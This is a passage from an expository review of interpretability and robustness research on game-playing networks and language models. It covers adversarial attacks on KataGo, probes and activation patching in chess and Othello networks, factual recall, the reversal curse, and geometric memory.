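The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues trained made legal moves on at least 90% of every kind of strange board, while the language models, when they answered quickly, made illegal moves on more than half of the random ones. Training probably explains much of the gap. The chess network went through 525 million boards almost five times, always in the same format and always with a legal move as the right answer. Chess is a tiny part of the text a language model learns to predict, and much chess writing covers well-known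 openings, where a model can predict the next move without working out what is legal.

A network trained only on chess can still fail on new positions. Tang trained copies of a small chess network with 25 million weights on different data. The copy trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time on new checkmate puzzles. Another copy, trained on 54,681 positions from games Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself, made legal moves only 28.3% of the time. The training sets differed in both the kind and the number of positions, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. The second copy also went through its positions thousands of times. A table of its training moves would take about 270,000 bits, a small fraction of what 25 million weights can hold. Its failure on new positions is what one would expect if it had mostly memorised its examples.

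The tests also differed. On the boards crowded with knights, Black has only a king, so White can never be in check or have a pinned piece. Chess960 starting positions have no checks or pins either. The specialist's strangest boards therefore left out the situation behind most of the language models' illegal moves. The specialist's four mistakes on promoted-piece puzzles were related, since moving a pinned piece also exposes the king. Both kinds of network seem weakest on the rule against leaving the king in check, which depends on pieces far apart on the board.

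Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing the ChessBench networks on their random positions. Comparing networks on the same boards would help separate the effects of training from those of the test.

### Go programs and rings of stones

Go is a harder test because its best programs are far stronger than any human, so general weakness can't explain their failures. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

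In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a network to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until a move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

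People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and beat the strongest program then available on a popular Go server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. The weakness therefore covers a whole class of positions rather than one exact sequence of moves.

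KataGo's developers began to repair it in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two other repairs. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a transformer. The table also includes a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Visits measure how much the program searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 version of KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

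| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
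| KataGo, December 2023, more training on rings | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, further attacks added | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

These are worst-case results, because each attacker was trained to find positions its opponent misjudged. They don't mean KataGo fails on most unfamiliar boards.

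#### What KataGo probably learned

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network has to estimate a group's liberties to judge whether the group is in danger, and Wu suggested that it does this by passing running totals from stone to stone. If the stones to the east have three liberties between them and the current stone adds one, it passes a total of four to the west. This works for a line of stones or a branching group. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again and a group close to capture looks safe.

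To avoid the double count, the network would need a more complicated method that tracks which points it has already counted. Wu estimated that large rings in danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so ordinary training rarely rewards learning such a method. As evidence, Wu noted that KataGo usually judges these positions correctly after someone edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation, which combined the rarity of rings with the way KataGo's type of network passes information. The transformer's defeat counts against the part about how information passes through the network. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect the training process, because a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes the flaw.

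If Wu is right about the counting, KataGo learned a heuristic that gives correct answers in almost every real game and fails on a recognisable class of positions. A lookup table would also fail on most ordinary positions, because it would have no entries for them.

Tseng and colleagues also found a failure involving Go's rule against moves that recreate an earlier board. In their "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but the rule blocks that capture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, yet Wu reported in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that its predictions in these positions stay the same when the version of the rule changes. The same shape is usually harmless in real games, where the rule almost never affects the result.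 By contrast, the chess network needed the rules of movement on every training board, and those carried over well.

#### Why the repairs did not last

After training on rings, KataGo could usually beat the attacks it had trained against. The original attacker won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 version, and after the nine rounds KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But attackers could win again by varying the ring's size or the stones inside it. Human players see these variations as minor and handle them about equally easily. Wu explained that fights involving rings can take a vast number of forms, and that too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to them.

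The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. So far, though, the corrections have behaved more like a growing list of exceptions than a new way of counting. Correcting any network by training it on examples carries the same risk. The network may answer correctly on those examples and close variants while the faulty heuristic still produces wrong answers elsewhere.

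## What do game-playing networks compute inside?

Tests on strange positions show that a chess network can apply the rules to boards it has never seen, but its moves alone don't show how it chooses them. It might look ahead, or it might respond to patterns that usually go with a good move. To tell which, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes one input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one position to the next.

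### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. To look for the concept "White can take Black's queen", they run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations and label each position yes or no. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations and test it on new positions. The probe has to be simple, usually a weighted sum, because a more powerful one could compute the answer itself.

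McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They tested the components of Stockfish 8's scoring rule, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 other concepts, such as forks and pins. They trained a separate probe for each concept, for each of the network's 20 layers, and for many versions of the network saved during training. For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe by

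r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. In a training run of a million steps, Stockfish's overall score was hard to read from the network before step 16,000, but from step 64,000 a probe on the tenth layer scored above 0.75 at predicting it. Many other concepts became easier to read starting around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. Early in training, the pieces left on the board were the best predictor of how AlphaZero evaluated a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A second training run gave similar results.

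The concepts also appeared at different depths. Probes for whether the opponent threatens immediate checkmate improved throughout the network, which suggests that AlphaZero looks at least one move ahead. Probes for threats in general and the balance of pieces between the two sides did best in an early layer and much worse later. The network may use this information and then discard it, or convert it to a form that a simple probe can't read. Someone who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that AlphaZero never computes it.

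A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to read anywhere in the network. AlphaZero may still have them, because the team restricted each probe to a small part of the activations, and pawn information may be widely spread. Probes also can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack.

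Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses a concept requires changing the concept and seeing whether the output changes, and McGrath and colleagues explain why this is hard in chess. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes its king to check, so one can't change "the queen can be captured" without also changing "the king is in check". Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, and its later layers may then produce nonsense. Deleting a single concept raises the same two problems.

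### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another to test whether the network uses the information they hold. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the network in Leela Chess Zero, run without the program's usual search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square and leave the rest alone.

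In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Without the rook move, White would lose the knight for nothing. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

To test this, the team ran Leela on the puzzle and on a copy with a small change that made the network favour a different move. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the probability of the knight move fell sharply, the replaced activations had held something the choice depended on. In the early layers, the square that mattered most was h6, where the two boards differed. In the middle layers it was h4, and in the late layers it was g6, where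 the knight lands.

The same pattern held across about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a smaller version of it does not. The team measured each effect as a fall in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the layer 10 activations on the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the 61 squares with no special role in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to take 50% to about 37%.

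A second line of evidence comes from attention heads, the components transformers use to pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a number that controls how much information passes from one to the other. In one head in layer 12, the number for the route from h4 to g6 was often large, as if the head were carrying the result of the rook move back to the decision about the knight. The team set this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

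Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the square of the player's second move before the first had been played. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

The three results are consistent with one another, but they come from difficult puzzles chosen to require look-ahead, and they concern a single line of play. Cruz (2025) extended them in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that Leela's choices also depended on the fifth move and, weakly, on the seventh, counting both players' moves. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing information about a later move in one line often made Leela favour the other, so the network seems to evaluate more than one line.

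Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 responded to the same pattern of captures whether the pattern came at the start of a sequence or two moves later. A table of positions has no such reusable part. However, the head mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, and a different head mattered more when it did not. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. In either case, many positions share these heads, so damaging them would affect far more than one puzzle.

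### Correct moves that later layers override

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from each layer of the same network directly into its output stage, which gives the move Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at a middle layer but not in the final output.

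The team collected 8,648 such positions, using the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues except that Leela had to fail. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the first move had been played, so it could find the rest of the solution. The look-ahead machinery was also working. Zeroing the number in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the correct first move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and a probe could read the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles Leela solves. Leela's value output, which estimates who will win, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

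Leela seems to drop correct solutions because it favors safe moves. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the solutions that it found and then dropped involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it kept. In the larger collection, it usually replaced the correct move with a quiet move, meaning one that is neither a check nor a capture. The late layers also gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

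To test whether this habit caused the failures, the researchers found the direction in the activations that made Leela favour moves reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations the opposite way in layer 13, just before most of the overriding happens. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 positions. On the general set, Leela solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

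The recovery figure probably overstates how many solutions the habit had blocked. With the same push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer, so the push seems to make it attack more in general, which helps on puzzles. The evidence that the solutions were present in the middle layers doesn't depend on this experiment.

The habit of preferring safe moves is useful in ordinary games. Leela's tournament rating was 2268 with the full network and 1670 when it was stopped one layer early. The habit is therefore a heuristic that fails in positions that call for a sacrifice. The same network also looks ahead, and its move depends on whether the heuristic or the look-ahead has more influence. Training did not reward the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct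 move.

Ordinary training had therefore suppressed these solutions without removing them, and someone who saw only Leela's moves would conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzles.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT gives cleaner evidence about rules, because its only task is to make legal moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer with about 25 million weights on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the network had to predict the next one. The input did not describe the board, identify neighbouring squares, or show discs changing colour.

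On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The team then trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still only 0.02%, which stored games can't explain.

Li and colleagues could read the board from the activations, but only with fairly complex probes. Simple probes that classified discs as black or white got more than 20% of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Simple probes that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right on up to 99.6% of squares.

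Researchers also used the probes to edit the network's internal board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. In the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, this kind of edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. One change to the stored board therefore affects every predicted move that depends on it, even in positions that training could not have covered.

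### One method or many local rules?

A person following a game of Othello would update the board after each move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work through the moves one at a time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding that one unit follows a rule about a single row. If the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is often right, but it fails when the new disc has not trapped anything in that row. The network seems to combine many such rules, which correct one another's mistakes.

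Singh and colleagues fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each unit's activity. In the layer they studied most closely, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 units (r² above 0.7). The others may take part in calculations that don't reduce to short rules. The network also has shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computed the legal moves before the full board was readable, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then.

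Othello-GPT may never have learned the rule about trapping discs, only many heuristics that together give nearly the same answers. Alternatively, it may have learned a correct general method that looks like many small local checks because a network with eight layers has to check many parts of the board at once. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also goes through the board square by square. On both readings, the network has shared structure that works on new games, but no single part holds the rule, so it can't be removed by deleting one part.

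Researchers still disagree about how important the network's internal board is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original experiments. However, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how networks extrapolate from a small amount of new information, and found that Othello networks relied more on which moves were legal than on the board. These results are compatible, because a network can compute the board and use it to find legal moves, yet rely on the legal moves when learning something new.

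The training data also makes a large difference. Li and colleagues trained one copy on about 112,000 championship games instead of random ones, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises a later test of a network trained this way. The network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these faults.

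Storage capacity may be part of the reason. If a typical turn offers about eight legal moves, recording one move takes 3 bits and a full game takes about 180. The championship games would need about 20 million bits, and the 20 million random games would need 3.6 billion. At 3.6 bits per weight, a rate measured on random strings, the network's 25 million weights can hold about 90 million bits. So the network could have memorised all the championship games but only about 2.5% of the random ones.

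Even the network trained on random games has not learned the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gives to illegal moves, not just whether its top choice is legal. That probability rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58.

### What happens when one rule is taken out

In published work, no one appears to have deleted a single concept or rule from a game network's weights and then measured everything else the network does. Singh and colleagues come closest. For each square, they picked two patterns of discs that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They silenced the units that responded to one pattern, then tested positions where only that pattern made the move legal and positions where only the other did. Silencing a unit has the same effect as deleting all its outgoing weights. The table gives their results for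 the 48 squares outside the centre of the board.

| Effect on the legal move | Silenced pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in its probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% of positions |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.76% of positions |

The deletion was incomplete and affected more than its target. In about two-thirds of the targeted positions, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also have supported it. Probability also fell for the pattern that the team had not targeted, by half as much on average, so some of the silenced units served both patterns. The two effects were harder to separate near the centre of the board, where lines of discs overlap more. Legal moves still ranked above illegal ones in 99.8%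 of the targeted positions, so a test of the network's top choices would hardly have shown that anything was missing.

The network represents the board less redundantly than the rules that use it. Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their probes used to read each square in layer 5, then trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than chance, so there was no second copy of the board that a simple probe could find. The researchers did not report how the network played without those directions.

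In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a network on an equal mix of standard Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. The network did not build a separate internal board for each game. Editing the board in one game with a probe trained on the other worked almost as well as using a probe trained on the same game. Deleting the board used for the variant would therefore damage the network's performance on standard Othello too.

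The network kept a separate small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that determines which game's rules apply. With this circuit silenced, the network still put 96.4% of the probability on legal moves, down from 99.9%, but the share on moves legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%. Chawla and colleagues also steered the circuit in openings that could belong to either game. Of the probability on moves that only one game allows, 48% normally went to standard Othello's moves. Pushing the circuit towards the variant cut that share to 1%, as if the network had forgotten the standard rules. Those rules were still in the weights, and pushing the circuit the other way raised the share to 68%.

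## How are single facts stored in a language model?

A network can discover the rules of chess and Othello, but it can't work out the capital of Australia from a rule. We would expect a network to store arbitrary facts like this as lookup entries, and most of the evidence from language models fits that. However, experiments on artificial data show that networks can also build a shared structure out of arbitrary links.

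### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

A transformer alternates between attention heads, which in a language model pass information from word to word, and *feed-forward layers*, which process each word separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading them as a kind of table. Each unit has two lists of weights, a key *k* and a value *v*, and for an input *x* the layer computes

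output = f(*x* · *k*₁) *v*₁ + f(*x* · *k*₂) *v*₂ + … + f(*x* · *k*ₙ) *v*ₙ

The dot product *x* · *k* measures how well the input matches the key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The function f turns negative matches into zero. The layer returns a mixture of all the values whose keys match to some degree, unlike an ordinary table, which returns only the value whose key matches exactly.

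The team tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of the values favoured the word that came next in their key's best-matching text, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

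This is weaker evidence for stored facts than the name "memory" suggests. A key that responds to television shows in general matches many inputs, so it isn't a lookup entry. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every unit in it. When a unit's top word did match the layer's, it was often a very common word such as "the". The formula fits every layer of this type, including one that does arithmetic, so the fit alone doesn't show that a layer stores facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes retrieval as one interpretation of these layers.

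### Recalling a fact about a named person

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced the path of a fact through two early language models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). It used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only those the model completed correctly.

Suppose the prompt asks which sport Joe Montana played (American football). The early feed-forward layers add information about Montana to the activations at the last part of his name, before the model has used the question to select any of it. By layer 22 of GPT-J, the words closest to those activations included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Information about the question travels separately to the end of the prompt, where the model will predict the next word. Attention heads in the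 upper layers then use this information to pick out the relevant attribute of Montana and bring it there.

The team checked these steps by disabling parts of the models. In GPT-2, disabling ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the share of words related to the subject by about 88%, while disabling attention in those layers reduced it by less than 30%. Blocking the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in slightly earlier layers.

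The attention heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute. In 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of the attention heads in at least one layer ranked the final answer first, although that answer ranked only about thousandth on average in the activations at the name. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single head also connected the name with the answer, and some heads held hundreds of such connections.

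Recalling a fact therefore uses both information specific to that fact and components shared with other facts. The link between Montana and football is specific to him, but the attention heads that extract it may do the same for many other athletes. Disabling those heads could stop the model from recalling other people's sports while leaving most of the information about Montana in place. Clearing the link from the feed-forward layers alone might not remove the fact either, because an attention head may also store it.

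### An attempt to decode recall unit by unit

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how the early feed-forward layers retrieve a fact. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two names before it can retrieve Michael Jordan's sport.

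In the model studied, two early attention layers combine the parts of an athlete's name, and five feed-forward layers turn the combination into activations from which a simple probe can read the athlete's sport. With most of the rest of the model disabled, these layers still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The team could not explain what happens inside the five layers. Retrieval takes several steps, because the units with the most direct effect on the answer were already receiving information about the combined name from earlier units. This ruled out the idea that individual units recognise a full name and directly add the sport. The team also considered a scheme in which the first of these layers give each name an arbitrary code and later layers look up the code. Arbitrary codes would contain no information about sport, so a probe should do no better than chance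 until the lookup begins, but the probe improved steadily from layer to layer. The team rejected the strict version of this scheme, though they thought it might be partly true, and largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work by one person.

In hindsight, Nanda and colleagues were not surprised that the model's fact lookup was hard to interpret. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps you work out that George Brett played baseball. Researchers can search the activations for the intermediate results of a procedure such as addition, like the carried digit, but a table lookup has no intermediate results to find. Training can also spread the table across the units in any way that gives the right answers. Small networks that the team trained to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers were just as hard to interpret.

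The failure is weak evidence that facts are lookup entries, since another method might find structure that this one missed. The team noted that 1,500 facts were few for studying five layers with about 10,000 units each. The partial success is more relevant to deletion. A fact can be a separate entry, in the sense that it gives no information about other facts, yet be stored in units that also help store many others. In that case, the model has no dedicated "Michael Jordan" unit that could be switched off to delete what it stores about him.

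### The reversal curse

A fact that a model can recall in only one direction behaves much like an entry in a table. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the example of the actor Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Language models that can answer "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" often fail when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. This failure is called the *reversal curse*, and it appears in models of all sizes.

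*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse as learning that A stands in relation R to B but failing to predict A from B under the inverse relation R⁻¹. In the Cruise example, R leads from a child to the mother, and R⁻¹ from the mother back to the child. This definition is more careful than the usual description, that a model learns "A is B" but not "B is A". The usual description can mislead because "Every sparrow is a bird" does not imply that every bird is a sparrow, so a model that doesn't reverse it is correct.

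Models that learn a fact in one direction, from A to B, often fail when asked for A given B, and the cause seems to be the word order of the training text. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), the models understood what an inverse relation means, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives the failure mathematically for a simplified model that stores its links in one weight matrix. Training on forward statements changes the weights that lead from A to B but leaves those from B to A at zero, so nothing in the model favours the right answer to the reversed question.

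Some training methods largely remove the symptom, which is failure on reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested methods that hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict A from B. The training data included many facts in both orders, but the test facts only in the forward order. One set of facts was about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey through Time*. Ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero. Training with hidden words raised it to 86.4% in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and to 45.0% in Gemma 3 4B, which predicts text from left to right as most chatbots do. When the training never hid the celebrity's name, accuracy was 0%.

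Even in the successful models, the two directions looked like separate entries, as the activations for a forward fact and its reverse were far apart. The team then subtracted one set of activations from the other to see whether the difference had a recognisable form, which would suggest a general operation for reversing facts. In Gemma, a simple probe could not distinguish this difference from the difference between two unrelated facts. In BERT, the probe mostly misclassified it as the difference between two facts about the same subject. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that their simple probes could have missed a more complicated connection.

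If the two directions of a fact are separate entries, deleting one may leave the other. Someone who wants a model to lose the link between Cruise and Pfeiffer would have to test both directions. The reversal curse applies to facts stored in the weights, but models can use a fact much more flexibly when it appears in the prompt.

### When a correct answer is only a habit of words

The text a model learns from also affects how it stores a fact. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for a particular animal. They taught these facts to existing language models using two sets of texts. One set stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other set implied each fact without stating it. For example, a text might list several cities in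 different colours, with Copperton in green, and then describe the capital of Andoria as green. A model could predict that last word only by connecting Andoria with Copperton.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3 8B.

| Question | Taught by direct statements | Taught by indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | 58.2 | 98.8 |
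| Reversed question | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Comparison that needs general knowledge | 65.0 | 84.0 |
| Question that combines two facts | 38.8 | 92.5 |

A model taught by direct statements and a model taught by indirect references performed the same on a simple question about the capital of Andoria. But the model taught by direct statements gave Copperton almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". It had learned that the words go together, but was much less able to use the fact in further inference. The model taught by indirect references could use the fact this way, so it had something much closer to a belief that Copperton is the capital.

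The two forms also depended on different weights. Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights a few layers at a time and found that the simple answers learned from direct statements depended mainly on the middle layers, while those learned from indirect references depended on the lowest third. Deleting a fact from one set of layers could therefore leave a version in the other. These models learned only 40 new facts from artificial text. But a well-known fact appears in ordinary training text in many forms, so a large model may well store it both ways.

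### A table of links and a map of positions

In all of these cases, the basic link could still be an arbitrary entry that other parts of the model use more or less well. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks can store the links themselves in a different form. Suppose a network has to learn which stations are neighbours on the railway line A–B–C–D.

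*Associative memory* stores each pair separately, as in a table. Each station *u* has an arbitrary code Φ(*u*), a list of numbers that contains no information about its neighbours. A separate matrix W holds the links:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ W Φ(*v*)

W = Φ(A)Φ(B)ᵀ + Φ(B)Φ(C)ᵀ + Φ(C)Φ(D)ᵀ

In the simplest case, each code has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with any other code, so each term in W gives a score of 1 to one pair of stations and adds nothing to any other. The links have a direction, as in the reversal curse. Starting from B, the score for C is 1, but starting from C, the score for B is 0 unless W has another term for the reverse link.

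*Geometric memory* has no separate matrix. It stores links in the positions of the stations relative to one another, so that the dot product of two positions is the score:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

Two numbers per station are enough for this line. A is at (0.47, 0.47), B at (0.77, 0.29), C at (0.77, −0.29) and D at (0.47, −0.47). These positions come from the top two eigenvectors of the table of links, which are its two strongest patterns. Neighbours score 0.50, stations two stops apart score 0.22, and the two ends of the line score 0. A station's score with itself is also high, but networks usually learn to suppress it.

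Deleting the link between B and C from the table means subtracting the single term Φ(B)Φ(C)ᵀ. In the geometric store, recomputing the positions from the two remaining links moves all four stations, putting A and B together at (0.5, 0.5) and C and D together at (0.5, −0.5).

| Pair | Table, before | Table, after | Positions, before | Positions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
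| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B and D | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric store originally placed A closer to C than to D, although nobody had trained it on this directly. Deleting one link also erased that information, which is reasonable because no route connects A and C any more. If someone makes a cruder edit by moving only B, so that its score with C falls to 0 and its score with A stays at 0.50, B's score with D oddly drops from 0.22 to −0.22.

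Adding a third dimension would allow B and C to be moved apart without changing any other pair's score. But this would add an exception to the map, much like the instruction needed to make 222 + 222 equal 555. A and C would still score 0.22, as would B and D, and those scores are clues that B and C were once linked.

### The path-star task

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested which form networks use by training them on a much larger map, shaped like a star, with up to 10,000 separate paths of equal length leading out from a central item. In some training examples, the network had to name a neighbour of a given item. Together, these examples covered every link in both directions. In others, the network had to give the whole path from the centre to the item at its far end. The team used 75% of the paths for this second kind of example and tested the network on the rest, so it had seen every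 link in the test paths but never a complete test path.

The first step out of the centre is the difficult one, because only one of the 10,000 possibilities is right. After that, each item has only one onward link. The team therefore also trained networks to give only the first step, so that the networks couldn't learn it from the later steps. On maps with as many as 50,000 items, accuracy on unseen paths reached 100% in the best cases, compared with 0.01% for random guessing. Mamba, a different type of network, also succeeded.

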